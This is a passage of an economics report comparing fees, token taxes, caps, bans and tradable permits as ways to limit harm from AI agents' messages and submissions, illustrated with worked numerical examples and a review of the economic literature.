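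With no rule, the recruiter and the shop together send 18,000 messages a day. The 4-cent fee cuts that to 10,000, which leaves everyone together $160 a day better off before the cost of metering and billing. If metering and billing cost more than $160 a day, the fee is not worth having. If the value of messages fell four times as fast for each operator, the same fee would cut only 2,000 messages and be worth $40 a day. The right fee would still be 4 cents because it depends on the harm, but the smaller response would make the fee less likely to be worth charging.

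### Taxes on tokens, computing and data centres

Proposals to tax AI multiplied in 2026, but most have little to do with this argument because their main purpose is to raise money.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how governments could raise revenue if AI takes over much of the work that income taxes now depend on. They favour a token tax in the form of a sales tax on AI services. Businesses would be exempt, because taxing what firms use in production makes them produce less efficiently. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save taxes on computing hardware for a more distant future in which AI systems both produce most goods and use up a growing share of them. They explicitly leave aside taxes meant to steer behaviour or correct harm.

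*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax charged as a percentage on top of the token bill. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe 10 cents on every dollar of tokens it sells. The tax would be owed in the customer's country, so a country with no AI companies would still collect it, and a company could not escape it by moving its servers. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts. If that failed, a standard rate for that type of model would apply, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues say that only these inspections would work today.

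In August 2026, Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, proposed a bill that would tax AI companies on their tokens or revenue and spend the money on jobs if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* pays more attention to harm than these proposals do. It considers charging data centres per kilowatt-hour and per gallon for the strain they put on local power and water supplies. Misinformation and catastrophic risks are hard to trace to any one use, so it suggests taxing the unusually high profits of the largest developers, while acknowledging that this would not separate good uses from bad. It doubts that privacy loss and discrimination should be taxed at all, because a tax would imply that some amount of each is acceptable.

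| Proposal | What it taxes | Who pays | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax on AI services | Tokens for private use | Consumers, through the seller | Revenue |
| Surcharge on token bills | A percentage of the bill, private use only | AI companies above a certain revenue | Revenue, including for countries without AI companies |
| Casar's bill | Tokens or company revenue | AI companies | Revenue for jobs |
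| Data-centre charge | Electricity and water | Data-centre operators | Less harm, and money for local costs |
| Excess-profit tax | Profits above a normal level | The largest AI companies | Revenue |

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research group, has the longest list of proposed taxes. They fall on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, employers who automate, and businesses and wealthy people in general. Besides raising revenue, Ramzanali wants them to make companies pay their fair share, discourage layoffs and check concentrated power. A few charge for physical harms, such as the taxes on data centres' emissions and water use. None of the 34 is a charge on messages, submissions or page requests, through which most of the harm from agent activity reaches other people.

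### What a token tax would miss

A token tax would be higher on a long, useful report than on a short, defamatory post. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, David Friedman objects to the investor Mark Cuban's proposed token tax on similar grounds, because a million tokens might go into spam or into valuable legal analysis.

The tax would match the harm poorly, as a rough example shows. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens. An unwanted email of 300 tokens then costs its sender 0.3 cents, and a 10% tax adds 0.03 cents. If reading and deleting the email costs the recipient 6 cents, the tax rate would have to be 2,000% to cover the harm. At that rate, an operator whose agent used 300,000 tokens for harmless research on a medical question would pay $60 in tax on $3 of computing.

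The spammer can also avoid the tax more easily than the researcher. Once a model has written an email, sending copies to a million addresses uses no more tokens. A spammer who wants a different text for each recipient can run a freely downloadable model on private computers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge this gap but have not closed it. The business exemption makes things worse, because a marketing company pays no tax on its tokens, while someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday pays in full. The exemption is sensible for a tax meant to raise revenue, but a tax meant to reduce spam would need to fall on the marketing company instead.

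Defenders of token taxes can fairly reply that they want to measure how much valuable work AI does, not how much harm it causes. Irwin and colleagues argue that tokens measure this work better than computing operations do. If an AI company halves the computing needed to write the same website code, a tax on operations falls by half, but a token tax stays the same. They also propose separate rates for different languages, which partly answers Friedman's complaint that the same text takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that strengthening existing taxes on income from capital would do more for revenue than a token tax.

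*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* offers a defence that does concern harm. Regulators often cannot observe the harm, so they have to tax a proxy for it. They can correct some of the mismatch with exemptions, for example for AI systems that do well on safety tests, though the paper warns that companies may learn to pass the tests without becoming any safer. A proxy works when it rises and falls with the harm, as electricity use does fairly closely with the strain on a local power grid. Token use is a poor proxy for spam, and safety tests of the model would not fix that, because the same model writes both welcome and unwelcome emails.

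Pigou, and later Kaplow and Shavell, argued for a price on the harmful act, so the economic case for a charge does not depend on tokens. For spam, the closest countable thing to the harmful act is the message. A mail provider or a website can count messages as they arrive, whichever model wrote them and wherever it ran. With a charge per message, the regulator also would not have to define a token or decide what counts as AI, since an unwanted message takes as long to read whether a person or an AI wrote it.

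## The case for caps and bans

A charge per message is the same for every sender, whatever the message does to its reader. Weitzman's test favours a cap when marginal harm rises steeply or marginal gain is nearly flat. Whatever the slopes, a limit may also be preferable because the regulator may not know which senders do the harm, it may be unable to check who has paid, and people may take a fee as permission.

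Governments also often choose limits over charges. Many close liquor shops on Sundays instead of taxing Sunday sales, and set hunting seasons instead of taxing the catch. Weitzman noticed that companies almost never use internal prices to run their own departments, although they could. Ford and General Motors had tried it about a decade before he wrote, then went back to ordinary planning. These examples don't prove that limits are better, but they suggest that the textbook case for charges leaves something out.

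### When nobody knows who does the harm

Suppose again that a clinic's reminders harm nobody and a fraudster's messages do 12 cents of harm each. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out the best single fee for such cases. It is the average harm per message, with each user weighted by how much that user cuts back when the fee rises. If a slightly higher fee makes the clinic drop nine reminders for every message the fraudster drops, the best fee is a tenth of 12 cents, or 1.2 cents. That fee preserves most of the reminders, but it also fails to stop most of the fraud.

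A charge can even be useless, as in an example from Diamond that Struyven (2012) presents in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, a set of notes for an MIT course. Two people get in each other's way on a road, and one responds to the toll while the other responds to crowding. A toll keeps the first at home, the second then drives more, and the best toll is zero. Something similar could happen in an inbox if a fee reduced ordinary mail and people then read the remaining fraud more attentively.

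But a regulator does not have to use a single rate. In *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities*, Kang (2024) studies the best schedule of charges for a regulator who knows how harm and demand are related but cannot charge people for the harm itself. That schedule can be a limit. For example, if the people who most want guns are also the most dangerous on average, the best rule may be a cap on how many each person can buy, or a ban if the danger is great enough.

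The recruiter and the shop show why. Their first messages of the day are worth 12 and 6 cents, as before, and the value of a further message falls by a cent with each thousand sent. Suppose each of the recruiter's messages does 8 cents of harm and the shop's do none. The ideal would be for the recruiter to send 4,000 a day and the shop 6,000. No schedule that applies to both can achieve this, because the recruiter gains more from each further message and will always send at least as many as the shop. The best common schedule stops both at 5,000. If each of the recruiter's messages did 18 cents of harm or more, the best common schedule would be a ban, even though the shop's harmless messages are worth up to 6 cents each.

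The best rate can also fall with use if the heaviest users do less harm per unit. When Kang applied his method to estimates of car pollution, the best rate fell as people drove more. It did 9.5% better than the best flat rate, a gain of about $2.5 million a year.

In his 2026 paper, Kang assumes that the regulator doesn't know the pattern of harm. It knows only the average harm and the demand, which it can estimate from users' choices. The regulator can choose any schedule of charges, as long as everyone faces the same one and each user's bill depends only on their own usage. It judges each schedule by the outcome under the worst pattern of harm that fits what it knows.

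In the worst case, all the harm from an activity comes from the people who do the most of it. The harm per user is then the average harm per unit multiplied by the largest amount anyone chooses, so only lowering that amount reduces it. A charge on smaller amounts would discourage useful activity without protecting anyone. The best policy is therefore to allow any amount up to a ceiling, free of charge, and nothing above it. The regulator should lower the ceiling until the average loss to users from lowering it a little more equals the average harm per unit. US law sets such a ceiling on pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that is also used to make methamphetamine, by limiting how much one person can buy in a month.

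Suppose the regulator knows that the harm per message averages 4 cents across the recruiter and the shop, but doesn't know the figure for each. The table shows the operators' daily gain minus the daily harm to others.

| Harm per message | Fee of 4 cents | Ceiling of 5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents from both | $340 | $250 |
| Recruiter 8 cents, shop none | $100 | $250 |
| Shop 8 cents, recruiter none | $580 | $250 |

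Under the ceiling both operators send 5,000 messages, so the total harm is $400 however it is split between them. No flat fee guarantees more than $100, and no schedule of any kind guarantees more than $250. Kaplow and Shavell had objected that caps outperform only crude taxes, but Kang's regulator can use a rising charge and still does best with a ceiling.

The result can change if the regulator learns whether keener users tend to do more or less harm per unit. If they tend to do less, the worst remaining case is equal harm from everyone, and the best schedule is a flat tax equal to the average harm. In the example, the 4-cent fee then guarantees $340. If they tend to do more, the ceiling is still best. A mail provider could investigate this by comparing complaints per message between the senders who gain most and those who gain least, although it would have to estimate the gains from how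 senders respond to a price.

Judging a rule only by its worst case is a severe standard. A regulator who thought the last two rows of the table equally likely would expect $340 from the fee and $250 from the ceiling, and would choose the fee. The ceiling does better on average only if the regulator expects the recruiter's messages to do more than 5.5 cents of harm each and the shop's less than 2.5 cents. That is possible, since heavy users of harmful things are often a small and unusual group. Kang cites a finding that 8% of American drinkers have 51% of the drinks. But this doesn't show that heavy drinkers do more harm per drink, and a regulator with any evidence on whether heavy users do more harm per use should use it.

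If the regulator knows even rough bounds on the harm, the best policy again includes a price. For beneficial goods, Kang shows that the best schedule is then a subsidy with two rates. The same reasoning for a harmful activity gives a low charge up to a threshold and a high one beyond it. If both operators' messages are known to do between 2 and 6 cents of harm each, the regulator can charge 2 cents for each of the first 5,000 messages and 6 cents for each one after that. The recruiter then sends 6,000, the shop sends 4,000, and the guaranteed result is $260, compared with $250 for the ceiling and $220 for the flat fee. When the harm could be very large, the second rate is so high that nobody pays it, and the schedule becomes a ceiling again.

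Kang's ceiling is a per-account limit, so an operator who can open more accounts escapes it.

### Rules that bystanders can enforce

A regulator who sets the right charge still has to catch the people who do not pay it. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, argue that ease of enforcement often decides the choice between a charge and a ban. If a government taxes liquor sales on Sundays, shopkeepers can record them as Saturday sales, so an inspector has to check the books. If it bans them, anyone who sees an open shop can report it. Neighbours enforce zoning rules in the same way, but they would not know whether a builder had paid the city a charge for the nuisance.

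In their model, an enforcer pursues a case only if the reward is larger than the cost. Proving a violation costs the same under either rule, but an unpaid tax also has to be discovered, while a breach of a ban is visible. Suppose half of the messages that agents send are worth 8 cents to their operators, half are worth 3 cents, and each does 6 cents of harm. Proving a case costs $30, discovering an unpaid tax costs another $40, and the enforcer gains $50 from a conviction. Under a ban, the enforcer would gain $20 by pursuing a case, so operators expect enforcement and stop sending messages. Under a tax, the enforcer would lose $20, so it doesn't check, operators don't pay, and all the messages go out, at an average loss to society of half a cent each. The ban therefore does better, even though it also stops the 8-cent messages.

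At a reward of $80 the tax becomes enforceable too, and it beats the ban because it lets the 8-cent messages through. Glaeser and Shleifer warn against simply raising rewards, because larger rewards also encourage enforcers to bring false cases. At a reward below $30 neither rule works. Agents with untraceable operators may well fall into this group, because recipients cannot prove a case against a sender they cannot identify.

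For agents, the argument supports yes-or-no rules about visible acts, which bystanders can help enforce, much better than it supports caps on totals. A person who receives an unsolicited message knows at once that someone has broken a ban on such messages, but cannot tell whether the total has gone over a cap of 4,000 a day or whether the sender has paid a tax. This is close to Weitzman's point about inspecting a mine's equipment instead of its seepage. Even a ban is hard for recipients to police if it applies only to AI agents and they cannot tell an agent's message from a human's.

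Enforcement costs matter less when the person harmed also collects the fee. A mail provider that rejects any message without a payment attached does not need to find out who evaded the charge. Glaeser and Shleifer's argument applies mainly to taxes that operators report themselves.

### When a fee reads as permission

Economists normally assume that a fee discourages the behaviour it is charged for. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested this at ten private day-care centres in Haifa in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and when they were late a teacher had to wait. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. They added the fine to a monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. The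 other four centres had no fine. In the seventeenth week, the six centres withdrew the fine without giving a reason.

| Average late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, fine withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations for this and say that they cannot decide between them from their data. Parents may not have known what would happen if they were late too often, and then learned from the fine that the worst was 10 shekels. Or they may have seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness not to abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

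A French town got the opposite result when it fined parents for late pickups. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied 32 after-school centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. From January 2013 the town charged late parents 1 to 10 euros per quarter of an hour, depending on income, and warned that it might exclude the children of parents who kept coming late. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96, though the first figure is an estimate from the records of 11 centres and there was no comparison group. The town had also spent a year working on the scheme with parents and staff, and it explained the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The study cannot separate the effect of this preparation from the effect of the larger, better-designed fine.

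Together the two cases tell against small fees more than against fees in general. Suppose embarrassment holds operators back from sending messages to strangers as much as a 3-cent charge would. A 1-cent fee that removed the embarrassment would then increase the number of messages, as if sending had become 2 cents cheaper. A 6-cent fee would still reduce it. A regulator unsure of the harm may be tempted to start with a token amount, which is where the danger is greatest. (An operator who already sends millions of fraudulent emails has no embarrassment to lose.)

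A ban avoids the problem because it does not put a price on the act. A limit of 100 messages a day may not, since an operator who used to send ten could read the limit as permission to send ninety more. It is unclear whether operators of AI agents would behave like the parents in Haifa. Many are businesses that already weigh the cost of sending against the returns, but the volunteers and hobbyists who run agents for fun are more like the parents.

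### When a ban is right

A ban is right when even the most valuable unit of an activity does more harm than it is worth to its operator. Each further unit is worth less and normally does at least as much harm, so it also does more harm than good. In the first example of messages, the first message was worth 10 cents and did 2 cents of harm. A ban would be right only if that message did more than 10 cents of harm.

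This condition alone does not justify choosing a ban over a tax. If each message does 11 cents of harm, a tax of 11 cents also stops everyone whose messages are worth 10 cents or less. The tax would still allow a message worth 15 cents, which is the better result, while the ban would block it. The case for a ban therefore also depends on the regulator being unable to set the right tax or to collect it.

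A regulator cannot collect a tax from operators who hide or who could not pay for the harm they might do. A ban also fails in these cases unless it is easier to enforce. A website can refuse an agent it cannot bill, but a court cannot tax or punish an operator it cannot find.

A regulator cannot set the right tax if it does not know who does the harm. Some activities are all or nothing, such as giving an agent its own account on a site where it can publish. Kang's analysis of all-or-nothing goods such as vaccines implies that a regulator with no information on how harm varies among operators, and which wants the best result in the worst case, should ban such an activity if the average harm is larger than the average gain and otherwise leave it alone. Suppose half of all operators gain $1 a day from such an account, the other half gain 20 cents, and the average harm is 70 cents. The average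 gain is 60 cents, so the regulator should ban the accounts. A fee of 70 cents a day would keep only the first half of the operators. Each of them would do 30 cents more good than harm if all operators did equal harm, but 40 cents more harm than good if the first half did all of it.

A ban of this second sort stops some operators who do more good than harm. It is justified because the regulator can't tell which operators do the harm, so it should end once the regulator finds out. A ban on something that is always harmful can stay.

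### What limits cost

The most common objection to equal limits is that they waste useful activity. They yield $90 a day less than the fee when both operators do the same harm, and $330 less when the shop does all of it. That is a lot to give up for protection against one bad case. Letting the operators trade quotas recovers the $90 but removes the protection. The recruiter would buy quota for 3,000 messages from the shop, and if the recruiter's messages are the harmful ones, the result falls from $250 to $100.

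Another objection is that limits suit the firms they apply to. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued this in 1975 to explain why governments use direct controls so much. Yohe's comment on their article, *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, summarizes their claim that polluters prefer quantity controls to taxes and have the political influence to get them. A firm that receives a free quota keeps money it would have paid in tax, and newcomers may find no quota left. Main and Baird (1976), in a comment with the same title, showed that one part of the argument, a two-person example, was wrong. The example was meant to prove that one consumer would prefer equal quotas to an efficient tax and the other would not.

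Glaeser and Shleifer argue that protecting incumbents cannot explain rules such as Sunday closing or hunting seasons, which treat everyone alike. Charges also attract lobbying. Weitzman thought that if an agency set prices while a legislature set quantities, the prices would be more flexible but the agency might give in more easily to special interests. For AI agents, the objection that limits protect incumbents is strongest against quotas based on past volume, which would favor whoever has sent the most messages so far. It also applies, less strongly, to a ban on writing to strangers, because firms that already have their customers' permission to write to them would face less competition from those that do not.

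Limits also become more expensive as demand grows. If hiring picks up and each message becomes worth 4 cents more to the recruiter, the ceiling with the best guarantee rises from 5,000 to 8,000. A regulator who leaves it at 5,000 guarantees $50 a day less than the new ceiling would, and finding that ceiling means estimating demand again. The flat tax avoids this problem where keener users are known to do less harm, because Kang's formula for it contains only the average harm. Demand for what agents do is likely to change with every new model, so a limit fixed in law would soon be out of date.

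## The case for tradable permits and mixed schemes

Letting operators trade their quotas avoids much of the waste that equal limits cause. Putting a ceiling and a floor on the quota price lets the total quota respond when demand changes.

### How a permit market works

Dales (1968), in *Pollution, Property and Prices*, proposed "markets in pollution rights". Dales doubted that anyone could put a money value on lost health, recreation or beauty. As Berta (2020) recounts in *Efficiency Without Optimality*, he therefore left politicians to decide the total amount of pollution. The government would sell rights to that amount, holders could resell them, and competition would set the price. To reach the same total with a tax, a government would have to guess the rate, watch what happened and guess again, which Dales called the "trial-and-error procedure". Baumol and Oates, who proposed such a tax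 in 1971, thought the adjustments would be easy. They are probably right in the case of a mail provider, which can change a fee and count messages the next day.

The stronger argument for permits is that trading moves them to the operators who value them most. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, proved that a competitive permit market reaches a given total at the lowest cost to the firms. Operators trade until one more message is worth the same to each of them.

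Suppose the recruiter and the shop, whose first messages are worth 12 and 6 cents, each receive 5,000 tradable permits. At a price of 4 cents, the recruiter buys 3,000 permits from the shop for $120. The extra messages are worth $165 to the recruiter, and the shop gives up messages worth $75, so each gains $45. If the regulator had given all 10,000 permits to the shop, the recruiter would have bought 8,000 and each would have sent as many messages as before, so the allotment in this example affects only who gets the money.

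If hiring picks up and every message becomes worth 4 cents more to the recruiter, the permit price rises to 6 cents, the recruiter buys the rest of the permits, and the shop stops sending. The total stays at 10,000 messages, whereas the 4-cent fee would have let it grow to 14,000.

### A cap with a ceiling and a floor

A permit market has the same weakness as any cap, because the total stays fixed even if messages turn out to be worth more or less than the regulator expected. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposes letting the total vary within limits. The regulator issues a number of permits, offers to sell more at a ceiling price, and pays operators a lower floor price for each unused permit. Between those two prices, the scheme works like an ordinary permit market.

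In the example with fast-rising harm, when operators send q million messages a day, the next message brings a gain of 10 − q cents and causes 2 + 3q cents of harm. The gain can turn out 2 cents higher or lower. The regulator issues 2 million permits, with a price ceiling of 9.5 cents and a price floor of 6.5 cents.

| | Messages worth 2 cents more | Messages worth 2 cents less |
|---|---|---|
| Permit price if the total stayed at 2 million | 10 cents | 6 cents |
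| Permit price with the ceiling and floor | 9.5 cents | 6.5 cents |
| Messages sent, millions | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Ideal volume, millions | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The scheme is worth $85,000 a day on average, the same as Kaplow and Shavell's rising charge. The two match exactly only because there are two possible surprises and the scheme has one price for each.

Suppose instead that the surprise is equally likely to be 1 or 3 cents in either direction. After a 1-cent surprise, the permit price stays between the floor and the ceiling, so the total remains at 2 million when it should move by 250,000. After a 3-cent surprise, the total moves by 1.5 million when it should move by 750,000. With the old floor and ceiling, the scheme is worth exactly as much as the plain cap. The regulator can do better by setting the floor and ceiling further apart.

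| Rule, with four possible surprises | Average value per day |
|---|---|
| Cap of 2 million | $80,000 |
| Cap of 1.75 million, ceiling of 10.25 cents | $83,750 |
| Cap of 2 million, ceiling of 10.25 cents, floor of 5.75 cents | $85,625 |
| Ideal volume every day | $86,250 |

The second row is what climate economists call a safety valve, a permit scheme with a price ceiling but no price floor. *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading* (Stranlund, 2009) shows that the best scheme of this kind always issues fewer permits than a plain cap would, and that its ceiling is higher than the best single tax when harm rises with volume. The regulator can issue fewer permits because operators can buy extra ones at the ceiling price on days when messages are unusually valuable.

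Roberts and Spence realized that more kinds of permit, each with its own ceiling and floor, could follow a rising harm line as closely as the regulator liked. But each kind would need its own market, and some markets would have too few traders to be competitive. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2022), in *Price-Responsive Allowance Supply in Emissions Markets*, solve this by auctioning a single kind of permit and announcing beforehand how many will be on sale at each price. With four surprises, the regulator would offer 1.25 million permits at 5.75 cents, 2 million at 8 cents and 2.75 million at 10.25 cents, with steps in between. Operators bid after they learn what messages are worth to them, and the auction closes where the bids meet the schedule. Karp's objection to a "smart tax" no longer holds here, since bidders need to know only the closing price.

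The auction requires competitive bidding and is worthwhile only where harm rises steeply. In the notation of Weitzman's test, it beats the best single tax by b²σ²/(2c²(b + c)). With two surprises of 2 cents, the advantage is $45,000 a day in the example with fast-rising harm and $1,000 a day in the one with slowly rising harm. If the harm line is flat, b is zero and a mixed scheme does no better than a tax, as Roberts and Spence found.

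Price floors matter more in practice than the examples suggest, because regulators often expect permits to be scarcer than they turn out to be. When a group of US states planned their carbon market, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, natural gas cost nearly $14 per million British thermal units. By 2009, the market's first year, it cost $3. Eleven auctions in a row closed at the floor price from the middle of 2010 until early 2013, and the states then halved the yearly supply of permits. A floor can also limit what Burtraw and colleagues call the "waterbed effect". If a mail provider drives a gang of fraudsters out of business, then under a fixed total other senders buy the gang's permits and the volume of mail does not fall. With a floor, some of those permits may go unsold.

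A price floor can also backfire if the regulator gives out permits for free and then pays for the unused ones. People could open accounts to collect money for messages they never meant to send. An auction with a minimum price avoids this, because an operator who wants no permits does not bid.

A mixed scheme cannot correct a mistake about how gain and harm move together. If a new model raises the harm of each message by as much as it raises the gain, the ideal volume in the fast-rising example stays at 2 million. The two-surprise scheme would then release extra permits on the worst days and lose $5,000 a day compared with the plain cap.

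### When permits should not move

Montgomery could imagine a market with many buyers and sellers because people who breathe polluted air usually do not care which factory polluted it. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* (Williams, 2002) shows that when units of pollution are not such close substitutes, fixed limits can do better than tradable ones, even if the regulator sets an exchange rate between units that reflects their expected harm.

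Suppose two mail services have separate readers, and each looks like the fast-rising example, with 2 million permits. The gains at each service rise or fall by 2 cents, independently of the other. On a day when messages are worth more at the first service and less at the second, operators who can trade between them move every permit to the first. Its readers get 4 million messages, and the second service's readers get none. That day is $80,000 worse than it would be with separate limits, because the extra messages do far more harm at the first service than the missing messages would have done at the second. No exchange rate would have helped, because the expected harm of the next message was the same at both services.

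| Average value per day, both services together | Harm rises slowly | Harm rises fast |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fixed limits | $512,000 | $160,000 |
| Permits tradable between the services | $527,000 | $120,000 |
| A tax at each service | $542,000 | $80,000 |

Trading comes second in both columns. Williams proves more generally that tradable permits are never the best of the three rules when the harms are independent of each other. The result changes if the two services have the same readers, because the harm then depends on the total number of messages, whichever service they come through. A permit market for agent activity should therefore cover senders who compete for the same people's attention or the same server, and should not let them move permits elsewhere.

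### Saving permits and revising the cap

Many permit markets let firms save permits for later, and a few let them borrow from the future. Economists have often counted this flexibility in favour of permits. Weitzman's (2018) *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* shows that, in a simple model, permits with this flexibility are never the best choice. The table above gives the same result if the two mail services are treated as two periods.

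If u₁ and u₂ are the surprises in the two periods, then over both periods together the best tax beats the best fixed cap by (c − b)/(2c²) times the average of u₁² + u₂². Permits that can be saved and borrowed beat the fixed cap by (c − b)/(4c²) times the average of (u₂ − u₁)². Both differences have the same sign as c − b, and the second is never larger in size than the first. So these permits can beat the tax or the fixed cap, but never both.

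Operators gain from saving or borrowing permits only when conditions differ between the periods. If messages are unexpectedly valuable in both, operators gain nothing by moving permits from one to the other, whereas under a tax they send more in each. A tax lets volume respond more fully than these permits do when a response is desirable, and a fixed cap prevents the response when it isn't.

Weitzman assumed that firms know both surprises from the start, which favors flexible permits, but they still came second. He also assumed that the harm in each period depends only on that period's volume, and that the regulator sets the rule once for both periods. Williams concludes that letting firms save permits suits pollutants that build up, but not those that do their damage at once. Junk pages in a search index could be the first kind. Submissions to a volunteer who can review twenty a day are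 the second kind, because permits saved in a quiet week would later bring in more submissions than the volunteer could review.

Flexible permits look much better if the regulator revises the rule regularly. Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, start from the fact that firms able to save and borrow permits will do so until today's price equals the price they expect later. Suppose a new model makes messages more valuable in March, but the regulator cannot respond until April. Operators expect the regulator to set April's permit supply to make the price match the harm, so they save or borrow permits until the March price equals the price they expect in April. The expected April decision therefore corrects the March price too, whereas a tax stays at its old rate until the regulator changes it. Pizer and Prest find that a tax is never preferable in this setting.

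Their result reverses if politics drives many of the revisions. Under permits, the mistakes that operators expect in April then affect their decisions in March, while under a tax they can ignore them. Which rule is better no longer depends on the slopes, but on how large this political noise is compared with real changes in cost and harm. For climate policy, Pizer and Prest estimate that permits have an advantage of $2 billion over five years, but say that enough noise could make it negative. Weitzman objects that their model makes a very strong assumption, that the regulator and the firms anticipate each other correctly. An auction that follows the harm line would need less foresight, because the supply responds as soon as operators bid. Burtraw and colleagues prove that such an auction beats a tax in Pizer and Prest's two-period case even when the regulator's later estimate of the harm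 is biased, provided that the closing price reflects what permits are worth to the bidders.

### A permit market for AI computing

In January 2026, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi proposed a permit market for AI companies in *AI Cap-and-Trade*. They want companies to use computing more efficiently, which would reduce emissions and let small, efficient companies earn money by selling spare permits. The permits cover the computing operations a model performs when it answers users. Training is exempt because Bornstein and Bedi fear that limiting it would hurt research. Companies above a certain size would receive permits each year, which they could trade or save. The permits would be free because companies might move abroad if they had to buy them.

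A company's allotment is A = O × B × C, where O is its output in computing operations, B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and C is an adjustment that the regulator can lower, for example for a company that runs on fossil fuels. A company that needs E units of power per operation can then perform A/E operations.

This formula does not fix a total, so the scheme is closer to an efficiency standard with trading than to a cap. A company that exactly meets the benchmark, with C equal to 1, gets permits for the operations it already performs, and if it doubles its output, its next allotment doubles too. A company that needs half the benchmark power gets enough permits for twice its operations. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, but total computing would still grow if demand grew faster.

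In their model, companies perform fewer operations when permits have a price. Each additional operation brings a company a smaller gain, at a rate described by a number k, and costs it a. Without permits, the company performs (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations. If permits trade at b per operation, it performs (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). With k equal to 1 and a and b both equal to 0.01, the number of operations falls from 10 to about 7.1.

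The second formula does not include the number of permits, so a company with 5 permits and a company with 50 both perform 7.1 operations and buy or sell the difference. A tax of b per operation would have the same effect. The model also takes the permit price as given, whereas in a real market a generous allotment could push it down to zero. And it treats the allotment as fixed, although the proposal ties it to output. A company at the benchmark that performs one more operation uses up one permit and later earns one back, so it has little reason to perform fewer. It still has a reason to use less power per operation, which is closer to what Bornstein and Bedi want.

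### What an agent permit could count

A limit on tokens would match the harm as poorly as a token tax, and trading could make things worse. Suppose a 300-token spam email is worth 2 cents to its sender, or about $67 per million tokens. Someone who would pay $5 for an agent to research a medical question using 300,000 tokens values them at only about $17 per million, so the spammer would outbid them for token permits.

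Messages and submissions are a better unit for permits, as they are for a charge. Each permit could carry a number that the sender attaches to a message. The receiving server would check in a register that the number was unused, cancel it and deliver the message. One platform could run such a register fairly easily. Across all of email, every server would have to consult the same register, and any server that did not would let in mail without permits. People who write their own messages would need permits too, because otherwise agents would pose as people. The rule would therefore probably include a free daily allowance, much as a journal might accept one free submission and charge for the next.

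A website could count requests for its pages and weight them by the work they cause. It might require one permit for a ready-made copy and several for a page that its central servers have to assemble, just as the blockchain network Ethereum charges more for operations that take more computing.

| Unit | Who can count it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or computing operations | AI companies and cloud providers | Privately run models, and copies of a message once a model has written it |
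| Messages or submissions | The platform that receives them | Differences in harm between one message and the next |
| Page requests, weighted by work | The website | The harm done by what the agent does with the page |
| Verified operators | A public registry | How much each operator's agents do |

A permit could also grant the right to run agents at all, tied to a registered person or firm as Hadfield and Koh suggest. A website could check it instantly, but it would not limit activity, because one registered operator could send any number of messages. If operators could trade such permits, the market would favour whoever ran the most agents on each one. Registration is more useful for supporting the other permit units, because it stops one person from collecting a thousand free allowances.

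Whatever unit the permits use, trading removes the protection that equal quotas give when the operator willing to pay most for permits is also the most harmful. The regulator could restore that protection by limiting how many permits one operator may hold, but for the recruiter and the shop, a limit of 5,000 would bring back the fixed quota and its costs.

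## Spam and mass submissions: whether a charge or a limit reaches the sender who does the harm

Supporters of fees expect a small charge to drive out harmful senders, because spammers earn very little per message. Others favour a limit on each sender, which they expect to hold down the total volume. Measurements of spam earnings show when a fee works, and the rules that conferences, archives and software projects adopted in 2026 against AI-made submissions show how effective a per-person limit is.

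### What a spam message earns

A sender's break-even price is the highest fee at which sending a message still pays. It equals the chance that a message succeeds times the gain from a success, minus the cost of sending.

In the spring of 2008, a group of computer scientists estimated how much spammers sell by studying the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked home computers that sent spam. They ran some of the machines that relayed the botnet's instructions and changed the links in the emails, so that anyone who clicked landed on a harmless copy of the spammers' website. Over 26 days, these machines relayed instructions for 348 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted about 83 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, at close to $100 each.

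Revenue would have been $2,732, or 0.0008 cents per email sent. If the receiving servers had charged only for the emails they accepted, the break-even price would have been about 0.003 cents per email. A fee of 0.01 cents would therefore have made the campaign lose money, and a 1-cent fee would have cost the spammers about $827,000.

The spammers' margin was thin even without a fee. Firms that delivered spam for others charged a bit under $80 per million emails, about ten times what this campaign earned per million. The researchers suspected that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves, because a customer paying that price would have lost money. They also warned against applying their figures to other kinds of spam, since they had only 28 sales from one campaign. But for the campaign to cover a 1-cent fee, people would have had to buy about 300 times as often.

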